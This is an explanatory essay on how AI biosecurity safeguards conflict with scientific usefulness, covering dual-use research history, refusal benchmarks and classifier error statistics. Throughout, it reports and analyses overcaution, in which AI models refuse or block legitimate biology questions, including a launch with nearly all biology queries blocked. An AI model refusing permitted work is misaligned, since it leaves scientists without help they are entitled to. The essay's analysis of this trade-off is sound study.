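# Scientific usefulness and biosecurity in AI: how far the two conflict

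## Dual-use biology and the two ways a safeguard can fail

Biosecurity is the effort to keep people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents. It has become a concern for AI companies because their systems can now answer expert questions about biology, plan experiments and analyse results. A researcher can use that help to develop a treatment, and someone who wants to cause an outbreak might use some of it too. Developers therefore restrict what their systems will do in biology. The restrictions also hinder scientists, doctors and students with ordinary questions, and people disagree about how much of this is avoidable.

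### Dual-use research before AI

Knowledge or a capability is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. One example is the production of live vaccines, which contain a weakened but living form of a virus. *Application of Traditional Vaccine Development Strategies to SARS-CoV-2* lists measles, mumps, rubella and polio among the diseases they prevent. To make a live vaccine, a manufacturer has to grow the virus. Max Theiler developed the live yellow fever vaccine in 1936. Manufacturers still grow the vaccine virus in chicken eggs, much as they did in the 1940s, and by 2023 more than 500 million people had received the vaccine, according to *The Yellow Fever Vaccine Journey*. Growing a virus reliably and in quantity is an ordinary skill in a vaccine factory, and a weapons programme would need the same skill.

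The same piece of knowledge explains both a toxic effect of snake venom and how the blood-pressure drug captopril works. The venom of a Brazilian pit viper contains small peptides that block a human enzyme. That enzyme helps produce a substance that narrows blood vessels, and it breaks down another that widens them, so blocking it lowers blood pressure. This effect is toxic in a snakebite but treats hypertension. Mathai, Nair and Alangode (2026), in *Animal Venoms Targeting Cellular Mechanisms*, describe how David Cushman and Miguel Ondetti purified one of the peptides and found that it lowered blood pressure but worked only by injection. The two then designed captopril, a simpler molecule that acts on the same enzyme. *Snake Venom Components as Therapeutic Drugs in Ischemic Heart Disease* credits captopril as the first drug to turn the toxic effect of an animal venom into a therapy.

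Both examples appear in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains why it finds helpful and harmful biology requests hard to tell apart. An assistant that declined every question about growing viruses would have been of little use to Theiler, and one that declined every question about toxins would have been of little use to Cushman and Ondetti.

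The policy debate over dual-use biology predates today's AI systems. In 2002 the US National Academies convened a committee under Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to ask how to reduce the threat of bioterrorism without hindering the life sciences. The National Research Council published its findings as *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. The committee observed that many methods for developing live vaccines can also have offensive applications. It proposed that seven types of "experiments of concern" require advance approval from the existing biosafety committees at some 400 US institutions. These included any experiment that would make an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine ineffective.

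The Fink committee preferred case-by-case review because it doubted that anyone could draw the line between legitimate and prohibited research in advance, in general categories, or from a distance. An automated filter on an AI system has to try to draw it in all three ways, since its makers write general rules beforehand and it receives little more than the text of a request.

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 on the committee's recommendation. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007) describes the board's early work for Congress. In one of its first cases, in 2005, the board considered a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus that scientists were about to publish. It agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and asked only for an accompanying editorial on the security questions.

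The board's members also came to agree that essentially all research might count as dual-use in some way, which made the term useless for deciding what to oversee. They therefore narrowed it to "dual-use research of concern". The NSABB's *Dual Use Issues in Life Sciences Research*, the summary of a 2007 meeting, defines this as research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" accounts for most of the narrowing, since nearly any finding in microbiology could indirectly help a weapons maker.

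How broadly to define the category is still disputed. In July 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern with one that bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning certain work that makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, states in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Biologists make much the same complaint about AI systems that refuse too many requests.

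### Two kinds of model

AI in biology refers to two quite different technologies. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text and can explain a paper, suggest why an experiment failed or write the code for an analysis. Biological foundation models are trained on DNA, RNA or protein sequences, and they usually predict something about a molecule or generate a new sequence. One of them, Evo 2, was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that scientists have used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

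Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished two risks early on. Language models might lower the barriers to misuse by passing on expertise and supporting people with little laboratory training. Sandbrink worried that combining them with biological design tools, specialised systems that include biological foundation models, could also raise the ceiling of harm, making the worst possible biological agent worse than anything available before.

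Many biological tools require skill in both biology and computing, and a language model that works as an agent (one that plans steps and operates other software) can supply some of that skill. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, cites recent tests in which agents already managed the initial steps of choosing and running such tools. The forum therefore wants developers to evaluate agents and tools together, since testing either alone can miss what they do jointly.

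The difference also determines which safeguards make sense. A language model receives a request in words, often with some context about its purpose, and can decline it, whereas a biological foundation model typically receives a sequence, which doesn't explain why anyone wants the output. Many biological models are also free to download, so people can use them without going through a company. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the biological tools that its assessors classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The dispute over refusals is therefore mostly about language models that companies run as a service, while the dispute over biological models is more about what goes into the training data and who may have the finished model.

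### Where a developer can intervene

A developer has four main places to act:

- Training data: the developer can leave hazardous material out of what the model learns from, as the makers of Evo 2 did when they set out to exclude the genomes of viruses known to infect humans.
- The model's own refusals: the developer can train the model to recognise hazardous requests and decline them.
- Provider-side filters: the company's service can run a safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and decides whether to block them.
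- Rules on access: the company can offer looser safeguards to users whose identity, institution and purpose it has checked, an arrangement known as trusted access.

Some services use a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The user still gets an answer, but a weaker one, which may be of no value to an expert with a hard problem.

Developers can combine these measures, which are not the only protection against misuse. Firms that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and would-be attackers still need materials and practical skill. The dispute is partly about how much a safeguard on the model adds to those obstacles.

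### Over-refusal and under-refusal

Any of these safeguards can fail in two ways. It can block or decline a legitimate request (over-refusal, or a false positive), or it can allow an answer to a request it should have blocked (under-refusal, or a false negative).

The two failures harm different people, and over-refusal harms the person who asked. A virologist goes back to slower methods, a doctor gets no second opinion, and if this happens often enough, patients wait longer for new treatments. Anthropic deliberately accepted over-refusal when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Launching without them gave people in other fields earlier access to the model, while biologists had to use a less capable one. The company wrote that it had expected this to frustrate biologists,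 and that it accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

Under-refusal harms people who may never have used the system, and in the worst case, an outbreak, there could be a great many of them. Under-refusal is also much harder to detect. A biologist whose question the filter blocks knows it immediately and can complain, but someone who obtains dangerous help has every reason to keep quiet. A company that listens only to its users will therefore learn of many over-refusals and almost no under-refusals.

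Even when a company looks for misuse, it may not be able to tell what it has found. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved researchers who wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic stressed that intent is difficult to determine, and did not present the cases as a sign that an attack was near.

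The same question may be legitimate when a vaccine laboratory asks it and dangerous when someone else does, so whether a refusal is an error depends partly on facts that are not in the text. Better analysis of the text cannot supply those facts, which is the main argument for trusted access.

### The disputed claim

A language model may not have to be less useful to biologists in order to be safe in biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, observe that some developers refuse broad categories of biology while others let nearly everything through, which suggests a dichotomy between safety and scientific usefulness. They also cite OR-Bench, a test of 32 language models across many subjects, in which the models that blocked more toxic requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. But that correlation describes only existing models, and a better-designed safeguard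 might do well on both counts. Marshall and colleagues also cite work, again not specific to biology, in which retraining reduced over-refusal without compromising safety.

There are roughly four positions on the claim.

One view is that the conflict is real and somebody has to put a price on it. If an answer would help a vaccine maker and a weapons maker equally, no rule about content can give it to one and withhold it from the other. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) works out a version of this approach for science funding, without reference to AI. The risk that a project imposes on the public is estimated, converted into money, and added to the project's cost.

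Marshall and colleagues argue that the conflict is real but limited, because they estimate that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe. If they are right, developers could withhold that fraction from general users, open a wider band of dual-use material to verified scientists, and leave the rest of biology unrestricted.

A more optimistic view is that usefulness is lost because safeguards are crude, and that most of it will return as developers refine them. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. In August 2026 the company retrained Fable 5's filter and cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests, although requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to that model.

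The last position is that the risk is overstated and does not justify even a modest loss to science. Its best evidence is a few controlled studies. In one, a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks relevant to virology.

That trial deserves weight because it tested people at a laboratory bench, where much of the difficulty lies. But newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested, and its participants did make modest gains on intermediate steps. Chan and colleagues cite it alongside a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, in which novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Anthropic assesses that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning capabilities they could not get from other available resources.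 David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in September 2026 that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the level of risk, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

The positions are partly compatible. Someone can believe that today's filters are crude and also that some requests will remain on which no filter, however refined, can satisfy both sides. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 fits that mixed view fairly well, since the company deliberately gave up some usefulness at launch, recovered a good part of it by retraining, and kept the block on professional dual-use work. The first three positions differ mostly on how much of biology is truly inseparable from its misuse and how accurately a safeguard can identify that part. The claim that the risk is overstated depends instead on what an attacker could achieve without the model, so even a perfectly accurate filter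 would not refute it.

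## The argument that only a small part of biology needs restricting

Most of biology has nothing to do with weapons, and the main argument against a forced choice between safety and usefulness starts from that fact. Marshall and colleagues make it when they introduce BioTIER, their test of which biology questions language models refuse. Biomedical research runs to tens of millions of published articles. Only a tiny fraction, they argue, concerns matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens, getting past biosecurity measures or engineering an agent that could cause a pandemic. Written out in steps, the argument is:

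1. Knowledge that could enable a catastrophe is a tiny share of biology.
2. People can tell it apart from the rest.
3. Developers can aim safeguards at it alone.
4. Safety therefore costs science little.

The first three steps are that hazardous knowledge is rare, that it can be separated from the rest of biology, and that restrictions can target it. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that legitimate researchers have little use for this knowledge. Even if developers withheld only the hazardous knowledge, science would lose whatever that knowledge was worth to it.

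### A short list of dangerous capabilities

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues made a related proposal in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), which is mainly about biological models and what developers should test before release. They observed that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society, so testing a model for every conceivable misuse would waste effort. They recommended testing for "capabilities of concern" instead. They identified these by taking the categories of risky research in the US government's 2024 policy and giving examples of what an AI model might do in each. At the time, only one of their examples, the design of virus variants that escape immunity, had been fully achieved and validated.

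Pannu and colleagues keep the list of capabilities short in two ways. They assess what a model enables a person to do, whichever organism is involved, because lists of named pathogens miss new threats and can give a false sense of security. They also rank capabilities by the scale of the possible harm. Pandemics come first because a transmissible agent can keep spreading, whereas a toxin or a non-transmissible pathogen can hurt many people but is self-limiting. Developers would then turn each capability into a standard test and decide in advance on a threshold and what to do if a model crossed it.

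Pannu has since helped develop a framework that applies similar reasoning to the data used to train biological models. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the framework would leave most biological data open and protect only a small part. It also states the conclusion of the four-step argument almost explicitly: "Responsible governance and scientific progress are not contradictions."

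### How rare is hazardous knowledge?

Marshall and colleagues do not measure the share of biology that is hazardous. Their diagram of it is conceptual, and the figure of tens of millions of articles is for the whole literature. Some older figures from scientific journals suggest that the share is small. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that after the American Society for Microbiology's journals adopted security guidelines in 2003, only 3 of 16,000 sampled manuscripts went to additional biosecurity review. The publisher of *Nature* identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as potentially dual-use between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none for that reason. The microbiology figure is more striking because one would expect hazardous work to be concentrated in that field.

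Rappert doubts that such counts show how much there is to worry about. The reviews depended on scientists noticing the potential for misuse in their own work, and several studies had found that few did. Reviewers also tended to take the benefits of research for granted while demanding evidence of the risks. In a 2007 survey of US scientists, nearly one in six respondents had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. The formal reviews never registered this level of concern. But only 16% of those approached completed the survey, so the respondents may have been unusually worried.

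The journal figures also cover only new papers. An AI developer needs to know what share of a language model's possible answers are hazardous, and that share could be quite different, because an editor considers what a new manuscript adds to the published literature, while a model can draw on all of that literature at once.

A bigger problem for the argument is that a small share of biology can be a large share of one field. If hazardous knowledge makes up 0.5% of biology, and all of it falls within a field that makes up 2%, then a quarter of that field is hazardous. A virologist could run into the restriction every day, even if a cancer researcher never noticed it.

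The amount of biology restricted also depends heavily on the filtering rule. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, ran three keyword filters of increasing breadth over a large collection of articles on coronaviruses and related subjects. The narrowest removed 0.46% of the records, the middle one 20.87% and the broadest 70.40%. Keyword matching is crude because a paper can mention a dangerous subject without containing anything dangerous, so a better classifier should remove fewer harmless papers. But the broadest filter removed about 150 times as much as the narrowest, so it is hard to assess a claim that only a tiny fraction of a field close to the hazard needs restricting without knowing the rule.

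Defenders reply that verified scientists would keep their access to dual-use material. In saying this, they concede that specialists need some of the restricted knowledge. These specialists could still get answers, but they would have to spend time and effort proving who they are.

### Whether anyone can tell it apart

How easily hazardous knowledge can be separated from the rest of biology depends on whether a competent reviewer can recognise it and whether it also has important legitimate uses. Some material is easy to separate on both counts. For example, Marshall and colleagues' most restricted category includes detailed guidance on evading the screening of DNA orders, which almost nobody needs except the people who test that screening. General methods for engineering viruses are also easy to recognise, but many researchers need them, so Marshall and colleagues place them in the band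 for verified scientists.

For the latter kind of knowledge, even a perfect classifier would not help much, because the same step can serve a treatment or a weapon. *Governance strategies for biological AI*, by Lu and Lewis, describes an example from drug discovery. A team had a model that proposed new medicines and estimated toxicity in order to avoid it. With a small change, the model generated more than 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Nobody made the substances, but the model was plainly using the same ability to seek toxicity that it had used to avoid it.

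Researchers sometimes do not know in advance whether their work will need restricting. Rappert recounts how Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents altered a mousepox virus and found, in 2001, that it killed even vaccinated mice. A reviewer who judged the project by its purpose would have classified it as pest control.

Recognizing the work that needs restricting is also harder than it looks. In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity considered two papers on making a bird flu virus transmissible between mammals. It first recommended publishing them without certain details. A few months later it reversed itself, citing new information about both the risks and the benefits, though its members split 12 to 6 on one of the papers. A filter has to make such judgments without the full manuscripts and months of deliberation that the board had.

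*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) describes a case in which caution turned out to be unnecessary. In 2013 a journal published the discovery of a new botulinum toxin but withheld its sequence, because the available antisera did not appear to work against it. Later research showed that they did. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what was known at the time, but it delayed other laboratories in checking the claim. The danger of releasing the sequence depended on whether existing treatments worked, which the 2013 paper had got wrong.

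Imperiale and Casadevall both served on the NSABB for nine years, and their assessment of its definition of "dual-use research of concern" is probably the most useful evidence on whether risky research can be separated from the rest of biology. The definition kept whole areas, such as cancer research and immunology, free of special oversight, but it worked badly on the research that remained. They argue that whether one can "reasonably anticipate" misuse is too subjective for most scientists, reviewers and editors to assess. It is therefore fairly easy to exclude most of biology from restrictions, but hard to decide which pathogen research to restrict. That supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument, which is that restrictions need hardly affect most biologists but may considerably hinder some specialists.

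US officials ran into the same difficulty in 2025, after an executive order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research". Staff at the infectious disease institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) listed the projects that might qualify, then shortened the list using their own judgement. In a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH called this inappropriate and said its principal deputy director had ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. In July 2025 the agency announced it was suspending funding for 40 experiments. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected, because the list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

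Tuberculosis research suffered particularly badly. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants. Many were for basic studies of how the bacterium interacts with the immune system, which help researchers find targets for drugs and vaccines. The NIH had meant to pause anything that might qualify, so it was bound to include some harmless projects. Even so, a rule that covered only a few dozen grants across all of biology stopped a large part of the research in one field.

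### Do tiers and better definitions help?

Marshall and colleagues accept that the threshold between hazardous and harmless knowledge is currently "a gradient, not a solid line", so they propose graded tiers. Tiers do not make classification easier, since three tiers have two boundaries instead of one, but they can make a mistake less serious. If a reviewer puts a legitimate question one tier too high, a verified scientist may still get an answer, whereas a single line would block the question entirely.

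The US policy of July 2026 shows why tiers are attractive and why they are hard to define. It bans federal funding for research on a biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible, and could have serious consequences for society. Research that "could potentially" lead to one of those outcomes goes to an independent review body, which ASPR says should try to reach a recommendation within 90 days. Projects in the review tier face a delay, while those in the prohibited tier get no federal money, so the difference between a substantial risk and a mere possibility matters a great deal. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the distinction "ambiguous as written". According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists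 who favour tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would complicate the rules.

The new policy takes the direction Pannu and colleagues recommended. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, says it shifts the focus from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of research. A list is easy to follow but misses whatever is not on it. A rule about consequences covers new threats, but someone has to predict the consequences. Pannu and colleagues recognise that lists are clear but still prefer rules based on capabilities. That seems right for a technology that changes quickly, though capabilities are harder to define.

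People generally agree on the broad categories of concern. Six of the seven "experiments of concern" that the Fink committee named in 2004 reappear in similar terms among the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. Most disagreements have been about which projects belong in those categories. Clearer definitions might reduce these disagreements, and RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that federal agencies adopt objective criteria that experts and AI systems could both apply. Pannu and colleagues similarly hope that standard tests of what a model can do would reduce reliance on reviewers' impressions. Such tests can show that a model has reached a threshold, but people still have to decide where to set it.

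### Aiming at the hazardous part alone

Even if experts could reliably sort individual pieces of knowledge, developers would still have trouble aiming a safeguard at the hazardous ones, because harmless pieces can add up to something hazardous. Writing about research in general, Rappert argues that scientific knowledge is cumulative, so it is often difficult to single out one finding as dangerous, and critics of such a judgement can usually point to earlier work that already suggested the same thing. He notes that assessments have rarely considered whole lines of research. For an AI system, the equivalent would be to assess a user's whole project, which would require the company to know more about the user and keep that information for longer.

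Pannu and colleagues' focus on capabilities partly answers the objection that harmless pieces of knowledge can be dangerous together. A capability already combines many pieces of knowledge, so a test of what a person can accomplish with a model would detect a dangerous combination. A developer can use such a test to learn that a model needs safeguards, but not to decide which future requests to block. Combining scattered findings is also much of what scientists want from a language model.

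Even a well-targeted safeguard cannot determine intent from the text of a request. The defenders again propose trusted access, which is only a partial solution. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that intent is harder to verify than identity, and that people can share credentials.

Targeting works better when developers leave some lesser harms to other defences. Pannu and colleagues' ranking was meant to decide which tests to run first, but it could also guide a filter. A filter that gave priority to pandemics could be much more lenient with toxicology, because toxins do not spread from person to person. Anthropic's retrained filter for Fable 5 was broader and still sent toxicology requests to a weaker model. Whether the extra protection justifies this restriction depends on how much weight a developer gives to attacks that could kill many people without starting an epidemic.

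### Who bears the cost

The four-step argument concludes that safety does little harm to science overall. Lu and Lewis object to reasoning in totals at all. They think the dual-use framing encourages policymakers to weigh aggregate risks against aggregate benefits, and then to look for the restriction that reduces the worst risks with the least harm to the benefits. Policymakers then try not to damage the benefits, but nobody is responsible for securing them.

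Lu and Lewis also want governments to pursue the benefits directly. For example, markets invest too little in new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases, so public money could support AI research there. Some policies would help both safety and science. If governments provided standard tests for dangerous capabilities, developers would not each have to devise their own, and the public would get more reliable information about risk. Lu and Lewis accept that some hard choices will remain, and they want the public to help make them.

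A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Rappert cites the ethicists Buchanan and Kelley, who argue that the usual framing considers scientists who fear constraints and officials who fear a bioterrorist attack, but neglects others, such as the people and animals in experiments. He also cites interviews in which scientists in sub-Saharan Africa regarded dual-use risks as hypothetical and worried more about failures of local waste disposal. They valued research because it could address disease in the near term. A restriction designed around bioterrorism would reduce a risk they considered remote, and it might delay the work on disease that they considered urgent.

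The benefits and risks being weighed are also uncertain. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that nobody can measure the value of research while it is under way, and that estimates of the chance of a serious laboratory accident have ranged from likely in the near future to almost zero. They propose starting from the importance of the scientific question and accepting more risk when the answer matters more to medicine. A review board could do that with a research proposal, but an AI filter seldom has enough information to identify the question a request is meant to help answer.

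The total loss to biology may still be small, but a small total can include a heavy loss for a few fields. Those fields include virology, on which vaccines and outbreak response depend, so part of the loss could fall on the same public that the safeguards are meant to protect.

### What would test separability

The argument depends mostly on separability, the claim that people can tell hazardous knowledge apart from the rest of biology. If hazardous knowledge is rare but nobody can identify it, a cautious developer has to block everything near it, so its rarity does little to limit the restrictions. Nor can developers target a safeguard at something they cannot identify. The evidence so far suggests that people can separate pathogen research from most of biology, and can recognise a small core of material with almost no legitimate use. It gives much less support to the claim for the material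 in between, and nobody knows how much of that material there is.

One useful test would be to have experts independently sort a random sample of the questions that virologists and toxicologists actually ask. BioTIER cannot quite supply this because its reviewers had to reach consensus on every prompt, which excluded the disputed questions that matter most here. Researchers would need to keep those questions and report how often the experts disagreed. They could also repeat the exercise a year later to see how many judgements had changed, as the one about the botulinum toxin did.

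A second measurement would show how much of the work of a vaccine laboratory or toxicology department falls within the restricted categories. If the overlap and the disagreements were confined to a few topics, developers could limit identity checks to those topics, and most specialists would be unaffected. If they extended throughout virology, tiers and better definitions would still help, but virologists would continue to bear a substantial burden for everyone else's safety.

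## How error rates, rare misuse and unequal stakes create a trade-off

Even if experts agreed on which requests are hazardous, an automated safeguard would still misclassify some requests. A safety classifier typically gives each request a score for how hazardous it looks. The developer chooses a threshold, and the service blocks every request that scores above it.

A filter's true positive rate is the share of hazardous requests it blocks, and its false positive rate is the share of benign requests it blocks. A filter can reach the ideal rates of 100% and 0% only if every hazardous request scores higher than every benign one. If the scores overlap, a threshold low enough to block nearly all hazardous requests will also block some benign ones.

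### How overlap produces false alarms

Suppose each group's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and both curves are equally wide. The standard deviation measures that width, and about two-thirds of a group lies within one standard deviation of its average. The detector's quality is then the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations.

A developer who wants to catch 95% of hazardous requests has to put the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the hazardous average, because 5% of a bell curve lies below that point. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, this threshold is only 0.355 above the benign average, and about 36% of benign requests score higher than that. The same calculation for other distances and targets gives these false positive rates:

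| Distance between the groups, in standard deviations | Benign requests blocked when catching 80% of hazardous ones | When catching 95% | When catching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 12% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

Detecting the last few percent of harmful requests can mean blocking many more benign ones. If the scores of harmful and benign requests follow bell curves with averages three standard deviations apart, raising detection from 95% to 99% nearly triples the number of benign requests blocked. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these numbers are only illustrative.

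### A stricter threshold or a better detector

Each row of the table describes one detector at three thresholds. The two rates, plotted against each other for every possible threshold, form a curve, and a developer who changes the threshold only moves along it. Lower rows describe better detectors. Improving the detector moves the whole curve, so the developer can block fewer benign requests without missing more hazardous ones.

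*RISA* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting refusals, includes a test of changing only the refusal threshold. Raising the threshold slightly reduced over-refusal on benign prompts, but it could also weaken protection on harmful ones, trading one kind of error for the other.

A common summary of the two rates is selectivity, or Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for a filter that blocks both kinds of request equally often and 1 for a perfect one. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) uses J because it does not directly depend on how common the hazardous cases are. This makes J useful for comparing detectors, but J alone can't be used to predict how many false alarms a service will produce.

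J also gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed hazards and a percentage point of blocked benign requests. A filter that catches 95% of hazards and wrongly blocks 5% of benign requests has a J of 0.9, and so does one that catches every hazard and wrongly blocks 10% of benign requests. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested two safeguards for biology assistants and found that both were clearly selective but restricted about 30% and 40% of the benign questions, well over the study's limit of 20%. The false positive rate is therefore worth reporting alongside J.

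Mahato also defines the utility-risk frontier as the set of settings that no other setting dominates. One setting dominates another if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. A developer whose safeguard is not on the frontier can make it safer or more useful without making it worse on any measure. On the frontier, improving one measure makes another worse until someone builds a better detector.

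Adding another filter doesn't necessarily help. If the model's provider already refuses 30% of legitimate questions, a later filter can't restore those questions and may block more. Mahato proves more generally that if the provider's refusals alone exceed the share of legitimate questions a developer is willing to lose, no threshold for the later filter can bring the total loss within that limit.

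### What the early general-purpose tests found

Before biology had its own tests, researchers measured both kinds of error across many subjects. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write toxic prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and rewrite them as harmless prompts that still sounded dangerous. Three other models removed any that remained toxic. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. It also has a separate set of 600 toxic prompts.

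The correlation mentioned earlier between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was strong, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on the hard prompts (1 would mean identical rankings). Refusal rates on these prompts are much higher than people would meet in ordinary use, because Cui and colleagues picked prompts that had caused refusals. But the correlation suggests that most developers had chosen different points on roughly the same trade-off curve.

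OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo moved along such a curve over successive versions. An early version refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts and a later one only 13%, but the later version refused just 62% of the toxic prompts. GPT-4 then became much safer while still refusing few harmless prompts, as one would expect from a better detector. When Cui and colleagues instructed four models to be helpful and safe, all four refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. Relative to the gain in toxic refusals, harmless refusals rose much more for GPT-3.5 Turbo than for Mistral Large.

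Later studies found a weaker relationship. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models and found a correlation of −0.39 between resisting attempts to defeat the safeguards and answering harmless prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers in 21 models with downloadable weights.

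Al Hasan and Biswas's result is consistent with a trade-off, because a correlation across models mixes differences in threshold with differences in quality. If quality varies enough, it can hide the trade-off that each developer faces. On OR-Bench's prompts, for example, their version of Qwen 2.5 refused 0.8% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of toxic ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7%. Airavata's developers could have improved on both measures. Qwen's developers had much less room to do so, and would probably have had to do worse on one measure to improve on the other.

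In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the trade-off through training. They created about 15,000 examples of requests that sound dangerous but have a safe interpretation, each paired with a response that explains the difference and answers the safe version. They then trained five small models on general material, with and without a sample of these examples. For Llama 3 8B, the share of useful responses to OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts rose from 45% to 65%, while its scores on four sets of toxic prompts stayed level or rose slightly.

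This is good evidence that over-refusal is partly a fault in training. However, the scoring counts a cautious partial answer as safe when the prompt is toxic and as helpful when it is benign, so a model that gave such answers to everything would score 100% on both. A partial answer may be enough for a general question but of little use to a virologist who needs a specific detail. The prompts were also designed to have safe interpretations, whereas the hardest requests in biology are those where the legitimate and dangerous answers are the same.

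*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors on matched prompts. Experts wrote 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, 30 of them biological, and paired each with a benign prompt on a similar topic, so a model could not appear safe simply by refusing the whole subject. Three AI judges scored the amount of harmful detail in each answer from 0 to 100.

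Among 26 models, lower risk usually came with more over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14, and refused 22% of the benign prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66 and refused 1.4%. But Anthropic later improved on both measures at once, which it could not have done by changing the refusal threshold alone. On the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Fortress*, which adds private prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a risk score of 38 and an over-refusal rate of 4.5%, and the later Claude 4 Opus with extended reasoning has 25 and 1.9%. Newer benchmarks still pair adversarial prompts with benign ones, including *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which has a benign counterpart for each of its 1,235 adversarial tasks in English and Korean.

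### When misuse is rare

Test sets usually contain plenty of hazardous prompts, but a real service probably receives very few. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 100 are hazardous, and its filter blocks 95% of hazardous requests and 5% of benign ones. The filter blocks 95 hazardous requests and misses 5, but it also blocks 49,995 of the 999,900 benign requests. Only about one in 527 blocked requests is hazardous.

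People tend to find this surprising because they focus on the filter's 95% figure and forget how few requests were hazardous. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is the share of all cases that are hazardous. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict misbehaviour by other models, adjusts its results for the base rate by assuming that 8% of cases are bad. None of the models it evaluated could miss no more than 25% of bad cases and also be right in at least 70% of their alarms.

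In a test with equal numbers of hazardous and benign requests, 95% of the example filter's blocks would be correct. That share would fall to 16% if one request in 100 were hazardous, and to 0.2% if one in 10,000 were. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text filter, estimates how often the filter's flags would be right at several assumed rates of harm, because a balanced test is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a human moderator would see.

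For half the blocked requests to be hazardous, the filter in the example could wrongly block only about one in 10,500 benign requests. If the scores for benign and hazardous requests each followed a bell curve, their averages would have to be about 5.4 standard deviations apart.

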